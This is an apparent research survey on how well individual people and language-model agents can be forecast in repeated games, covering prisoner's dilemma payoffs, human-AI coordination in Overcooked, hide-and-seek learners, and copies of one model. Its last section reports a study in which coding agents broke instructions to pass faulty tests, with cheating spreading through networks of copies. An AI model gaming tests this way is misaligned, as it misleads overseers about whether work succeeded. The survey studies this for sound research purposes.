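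Observing each person twice in the same situation isn't enough to determine the highest possible accuracy. Suppose people's two choices differ 20% of the time. Everyone might have an 11% chance of departing from their usual choice, in which case the highest possible accuracy would be 89%. Or 60% of people might never change while the other 40% choose between two options at random with equal probability, in which case it would be 80%. Researchers would need more repetitions to tell these cases apart and to estimate the best possible log loss.

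Individual predictability is hard to test in a repeated game because the same situation rarely comes back, since even five rounds allow 1,024 different histories. *Reason to Play* (2026) describes this problem in data from people learning video games in a brain scanner. In one game, 14 of 21 participants had produced a unique sequence of actions by the fifth step. Repeated attempts by the same person didn't help, because the person had learned something in between. The paper suggests using attempts made after a player has mastered the game, when most of the remaining variation comes from how the player carries out each action.

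Several existing designs solve part of the problem. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) uses an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer with a fixed strategy. Each of the four possible outcomes of the last round would come up 15 times on average, so one could compare how a person responded to the same outcome on different occasions. But if players also react to older rounds, the comparison would include those reactions as noise, and the estimated ceiling on prediction would be too low. The same people would also have to play again at a later date to separate a lasting policy from a passing mood.

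In the experiment behind *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026), participants played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and chose one of ten complete strategies before each. A complete strategy covers every possible history, so a person's choices can be compared across games even when the histories differ. The consistency of those choices in the later games, when people had less left to learn, could provide a ceiling on how accurately their strategies can be predicted. This ceiling would not account for the mistakes and improvisation that occur when people choose each move as they go.

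Some evidence suggests that players are consistent within a session. *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network in which individual cooperation rates were very stable over time. In an average round, 73% of participants took the same action in all their games. However, someone may keep cooperating because their neighbours do, so this stability doesn't show how predictable that person would be with other partners.

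No study appears to have estimated a noise ceiling for people's moves in a repeated game. Park and colleagues come closest, with five one-off decisions for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, which participants made again two weeks later. On a scale from 0 to 1, these were the average errors in predicting a participant's original choices:

| Forecast | Average error |
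|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Average choice of all participants | 0.28 |
| Digital twins | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| Model trained on other participants' choices | 0.24 |
| The participant's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

The interviews and surveys that had helped so much with predicting opinions didn't help here. The trained model did better than predicting the average choice, even though it gave nearly everyone the same answer. This is possible because a different single guess can have a lower absolute error than the average. If 60% of people give everything and 40% give nothing, predicting the average of 0.6 for everyone has a mean error of 0.48, while predicting "everything" has a mean error of 0.40.

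The best single guess in these games may therefore have an error of about 0.24, not far above the 0.21 from using people's own later choices as predictions. If so, there is less to gain from predicting individuals than the comparison with the average suggests. But the later choices contain noise too, so a forecaster with several earlier choices by the same person might do better than 0.21. One-off games also leave out what a player reveals by responding to a partner over many rounds.

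## When individual forecasts change what the forecasting agent should do

A better forecast is useful only if it leads to a better action. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it can't improve the action, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In a repeated game, an opponent's later moves may depend on the forecaster's own, and a forecast that leaves this out can be accurate and still lead to poor decisions.

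### A ten-round prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Half of its possible opponents play tit-for-tat, the other half always defect, and nobody makes mistakes. If the agent assumes that its opponent cooperates with a fixed probability q in each round, it expects 1 + 4q points per round from defecting and 3q from cooperating. Defecting looks better for every q, so the agent always defects. It earns 14 points against a tit-for-tat player and 10 against a defector, or 12 on average.

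The agent's own data will seem to confirm its model. While it defects, tit-for-tat players cooperate only in the first round, so opponents cooperate 5% of the time overall. With q at 5%, the coin model correctly predicts average earnings of 12 points. It also predicts that an agent that always cooperated would earn 1.5 points. That agent would actually earn 15, because tit-for-tat players would cooperate in return, but an agent that never cooperates won't find this out.

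Other policies do much better:

| Policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 1 | 16.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect in the last round | 32 | 9 | 20.5 |
| Best policy for each type, known in advance | 32 | 10 | 21 |

Tit-for-tat earns 19.5 points without forecasting the opponent's type. An agent that knows when the game ends can play tit-for-tat but defect in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. This raises its average to 20.5 points, the highest possible without knowing the opponent's type in advance. Constant defection earns 9 points less than an agent that does know the type in advance. Ignoring how opponents respond accounts for 8.5 of those points, and not knowing the opponent's type at the start accounts for the other 0.5.

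More accurate individual cooperation rates would not have helped. An agent that knew that one opponent cooperates 10% of the time and another never does would still defect against both if it treated those rates as fixed. Reacting to the opponent's moves does help. An agent that knew the population but didn't react could earn at most 16.5 points. Reacting can add another 4 points, and tit-for-tat gets most of them by copying the opponent's previous move.

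The mix of opponents has little effect on which strategy is better. If a share s of them play tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns 9 + 21s points on average and constant defection earns 10 + 4s, so tit-for-tat is better whenever s is above 1/17, or about 6%.

In other games, no simple reaction suits every opponent. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of matching pennies as the matcher, winning or losing one point per round. Half of its opponents always show the same side and half alternate, with a coin toss deciding the first move. If the agent copies the opponent's last move, it wins the last nine rounds against opponents who repeat and loses them against those who alternate, so it breaks even on average. If it uses the first two moves to identify the opponent's type, it wins the remaining eight rounds. The individual forecast is worth an average of 8 points because the two types require opposite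 responses.

Finding out an opponent's type can also lower the agent's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, opening with a defection reveals the type and can still lead to an average of 20.5 points. But if grim trigger players replaced the tit-for-tat players, the same opening would reduce the agent's score against them from 32 to 14, because they would never cooperate again.

### Policies that work with many partners

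Tit-for-tat's success suggests that a robust policy, one that does well with many kinds of partner, might replace individual forecasts. Researchers have tested this idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks fill a pot with ingredients, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward for each soup.

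When two agents share a reward, a mistake by one lowers the reward for both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that expects the human to play perfectly chooses an option worth 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses an option worth 8 points if the human plays perfectly, but gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

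Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern in their Overcooked experiments. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a model that imitated human players. The researchers also fitted a human model to a few recorded games in each kitchen and trained another agent to work with it. This agent did much better than the self-trained agents when paired with a second human model, fitted to different games. It also did better with real people in most kitchens, though by a smaller margin.

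The human model was the same for everyone and predicted real people rather poorly. It still helped because it captured roughly how people act in each situation. But a planning program that calculated near-optimal actions against the model did well only when the model was exactly right. When the program's partner differed from the model, the two could get stuck, and the program sometimes did much worse.

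Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used no human model. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96. These partners differed in habits and skill and didn't learn, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

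The new agent and a model that imitated people served 10.6 soups per game together, compared with 4.7 when the model played with an agent trained only with the fully trained partners. With partners that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than one trained with a human model, and people preferred working with it. However, that human model was trained on only half the data from five recorded games per kitchen, so a better model might have narrowed the gap.

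This robust policy still uses the partner's history. The agent has a memory and can change its behaviour during a game. Its training resembles that of a single predictor trained on everybody's histories, except that the network outputs an action instead of a forecast. The result therefore shows that an agent can do without an explicit forecast, but not that it can ignore differences between partners.

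*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives more direct evidence that these differences matter. An agent trained on several deliberately different conventions, or ways of dividing up the work, was the only one to score higher with people than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25. The result was only just statistically significant. The convention an agent learns by playing with itself worked well in about half of the situations that called for a particular convention, so the agent needed to know others too.

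A robust policy can fail with partners unlike any it trained with. All of Strouse and colleagues' training partners were rewarded only for serving soup, but a person might also insist on making every delivery. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how real players and models of them divided the cooking and deliveries. The models did not cover the full range of human behaviour, so a policy that scores well with such a model may not score well with people.

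In competitive games, the usual robust policy is equilibrium play, which guarantees a result but doesn't exploit a predictable opponent. In O'Neill's card game, the equilibrium mixture wins the first player 40% of rounds against anybody. Always playing the joker would win 72% against the opponent with the 72% joker rate, but nothing if that opponent noticed and stopped playing jokers. A compromise is to play the joker with probability w, which should be higher when the forecast is more certain, and the equilibrium mixture otherwise. This wins 40 + 32w percent of rounds against the predictable opponent and at least 40(1 − w) percent against anyone. With w at 0.25, those figures are 48% and 30%.

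*EpiAgent* (2026) measured how much it helps to predict an opponent's style of play in a bargaining game and in Kuhn poker, a simple form of poker. The players were small language models, each with a secretly assigned style. One trained model guessed its opponent's style before each action. In poker, it averaged 0.07 points with a randomly chosen guess, 0.18 with its own guess and 0.21 when told the true style. The corresponding averages in bargaining were 0.21, 0.29 and 0.35.

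These gaps probably overstate the value of a forecast, since a random guess is usually wrong and may mislead the player. A fairer comparison is with a model that had similar training but made no guess. In games without illegal moves, the model that guessed did better by about 0.07 points in poker and 0.05 in bargaining. Forecasting an opponent's type therefore seems to help an already trained policy, though less than the comparison with random guesses suggests.

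### Hide-and-seek against opponents that learn

An opponent that plays heads 70% of the time out of fixed habit will keep doing so however often the forecaster takes advantage of it, but one that learns will notice and change. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* that people and language models playing rock-paper-scissors mostly won more often against programs with fixed habits than against programs that adapted, although a player who understood the adaptive programs could have beaten them every time.

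Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separated the skills that such a game requires. They had language models play hide-and-seek, which is matching pennies played for points, with the seeker as the matcher. Each match had 50 rounds. The main opponents were three learning programs. The simplest learned how often the model chose each action, and the other two also allowed for the possibility that the model was learning about them. Xie and colleagues knew the exact probability that each program would choose each action, and what it predicted the model would do.

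Better play didn't require good forecasts. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at first lost about 14 points per match to the most complex learner. After training on examples of good moves, it won 2 points as seeker and lost 1 as hider. A version trained to write out its view of the opponent before choosing also played better, but its forecasts on six short histories had a mean squared error of 0.131 against the true probabilities, worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%.

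This is possible because the seeker's choice depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. A seeker should look in a place whether it thinks the hider has a 51% or a 95% chance of choosing it. Forecasts can therefore be far too extreme without losing the seeker any points, while a small error near 50% can reverse the decision.

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen to forecast the opponent's probabilities directly. When they told it the opponent's type and settings, its error was 0.012, or typically about 11 percentage points. When they withheld them, its error on the same decisions rose to 0.052, or about 23 points. Most of the accuracy depended on this information, which an agent in a real game has to infer.

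More suitable training recovered some of the loss. Xie and colleagues further trained two copies of the model in the same way, except that one copy always saw the opponent's details and the other saw them only half the time. On new games without the details, the first copy had an error of 0.049 and the second 0.034. Forecasts improved for the two more complex learners but became worse for the simplest one.

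GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, had a similar difficulty. When Xie and colleagues gave it the exact rules by which an opponent learned, it usually calculated the right probabilities. Without the rules, its reports of what the opponent believed had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess. Asking it to report the opponent's belief before forecasting did not reliably improve the forecast.

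When GPT-5.4 received the opponent's true belief, its forecast error on 54 decisions from six recorded matches fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best action 96.3% of the time instead of 66.7%. This belief nearly reveals the opponent's next move, since a seeker will look where it expects the hider to be. Still, the test shows that GPT-5.4 was much more reliable at using correct information about its opponent than at inferring that information from the history.

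Most of these forecasts came from recorded games, so opponents couldn't react to how the model used the forecasts. The same was true of Kolumbus and Noti's networks. Xie and colleagues have not yet tested the forecast-trained models in live play.

### When both players predict each other

Someone who knew the rules of the hide-and-seek programs could forecast them exactly. If both players are perfectly rational and each is trying to forecast the other, accurate forecasts may be impossible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved this under the following assumptions:

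- Two players repeat a game such as matching pennies, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players use all their actions in every equilibrium.
- Before the first round, chance changes each payoff by a small amount. The players know their own payoffs but not each other's.
- Both players choose whatever maximises their expected earnings given their forecasts. They can care about the future to any degree.
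- They forecast only from observed moves, using any method they like.

A good forecast in this setting only has to give nearly the right probability for each of the opponent's actions, not predict which one the opponent will take. Foster and Young proved that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to forecast even this well. The players' policies also fail to settle near any equilibrium. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* states that forecast probabilities differ substantially from the actual ones "a positive fraction of the time".

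The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose both forecasts are accurate and the matcher is certain to play heads. The mismatcher will foresee this and play tails. But the matcher would foresee that and play tails too, which contradicts the assumption. The same problem arises whenever both players' choices are certain, so at least one of them must be randomising.

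A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If the matcher gets 1.03 for matching heads and 1 for matching tails, and loses 1 otherwise, it will randomise only if its forecast of heads is exactly 2/4.03, or about 49.63%. At 49.64% it will play heads for certain. The forecast comes from past moves and the method of learning, neither of which depends on the matcher's exact payoffs. Since those payoffs could have been any of infinitely many values, the chance that the forecast exactly equals the value needed for indifference is zero. For players who plan ahead, Foster and Young need a longer argument, but the contradiction again comes from requiring exact indifference.

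The result is compatible with the guarantee for type inference, which limits the total loss if the true type is on the list. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that rational players learn to predict each other if each gives some initial probability to the other's actual policy. Foster and Young's example shows how this condition can fail. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. Acting rationally on that belief, each will nearly always prefer one side and play it with certainty, a policy that the other has ruled out.

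An observer may have an easier task than the players, because the average frequency of each action can still converge over time, as it does under fictitious play in matching pennies. The observer can then forecast those averages even though the players can't forecast each other's actions. A forecaster who tests a method by watching games can therefore overestimate how well it would work for a player.

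*The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning* describes the result as an uncertainty principle that holds even if the game goes on forever. But the proof depends on players switching completely from one action to the other at the slightest difference in expected payoff. If their probabilities changed gradually, accurate forecasts could be possible, as in the stochastic version of fictitious play. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how well anyone can forecast people or language models.

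### Are copies of one model alike?

Many copies of the same language model can run at once. If they have the same weights, settings and instructions, they follow the same policy, so a forecaster can pool their records without the bias that lasting individual differences cause when people's records are pooled. The forecast still has to account for the input each copy has received.

Teo (2026) tested how similar such copies are in a guessing game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 will choose 33, one who expects them to average 33 will choose 22, and so on. The number of these steps a player takes is their level of reasoning.

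Teo used Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Copies with the same settings mostly gave one or two answers, while people's guesses covered several levels. On a measure of relative spread, copies with the same settings scored 0.109, a mixture of models and settings scored 0.179, and people scored 0.200. Raising the temperature spread out the guesses around one level but didn't create groups at other levels. An average therefore describes copies with the same settings better than it describes people.

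A forecast for a model may not apply to the same model with different settings. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen guessed about 0.9 on average when Teo stored its weights with four bits each, 44.5 with eight bits and 39.2 with sixteen. Compression had no consistent effect in the other game Teo studied, a public goods game, so this case may be unusual. Still, a forecaster who knew only the model's name and size could have been wrong by more than 40 points.

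In the public goods game, the models' contributions also changed less over time than people's did, staying flat or rising slightly while human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. If newer models behaved the same way, a forecaster could learn a copy's contribution level once and rely on it for the rest of the game.

Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment suggests that more capable models adapt much more than less capable ones. They compared 411 people with four language models in 300-round games against 15 programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 learned faster than people how to beat the programs that had fixed habits. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, won less often as its games went on.

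To compare how the players chose, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a short program to predict each group's moves, then tested each program on the other groups. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models' moves almost as well as those of the model they were written for, but none predicted people's moves as well as the program written for people. The program for GPT OSS 120B did not predict the other groups' moves well.

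This may be because the programs for people and GPT OSS 120B forecast the opponent only from how often it had made each move, while those for the three stronger models also used what had come before each move. However, Wang and colleagues refitted each program's numerical settings to every new group. The stronger models may therefore share a general way of choosing moves but differ in how fast they learn or how often they repeat a move. The human program also describes average play, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and experts might play quite differently.

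Results from older models give another reason not to use one average for all language models. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors against a bot that repeated its move after a loss and switched to the move it had just beaten after a win. On average, the models finished 15.6 points behind the bot. But Claude 3.7 finished 13.3 points ahead and DeepSeek-R1 finished 52.7 behind, so the average would have been little help in choosing a model.

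### Cheating among copies of one model

Identical copies of an agent can behave very differently once they see different things. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with AI agents that wrote code. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

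In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid made one agent in each network cheat every round and another 64 submit honest code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents gave no warnings, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

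The overall cheating rate doesn't describe either agents with a cheating neighbour or agents without one, and relying on it could waste a supervisor's effort. Suppose 55 of 256 agents have a neighbour that cheated in the last round, and 44% of those 55 will cheat, compared with 2% of the rest. About 28 agents will cheat, or 11% of the total. A supervisor who checks 55 agents at random can expect to catch about six cheaters, while one who checks the 55 with a cheating neighbour can expect to catch about 24.

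Copying may not explain the whole gap between the two groups. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, yet 11% of agents cheated in the first round after its cheat, so some must have cheated without seeing it. They may have done so because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In another experiment by Vaid, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail it, compared with none of those shown an empty record. The problem also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second one, although those networks also contained a planted cheater.

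Vaid found stronger evidence of copying in experiments that controlled what each agent saw. Adding one cheat, marked as accepted, to the record of teammates' work raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96% and the older GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A forecaster therefore needs to know which model an agent runs on and what that agent has seen.

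A warning can also change the forecast. When the honest agents in the networks pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. Someone who had measured only the 30% rate could not have predicted the lower rate.

An earlier cheat influenced agents mainly while they could still see it. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A forecaster of these agents would learn more from the current conversation than from a long history of what earlier copies did.
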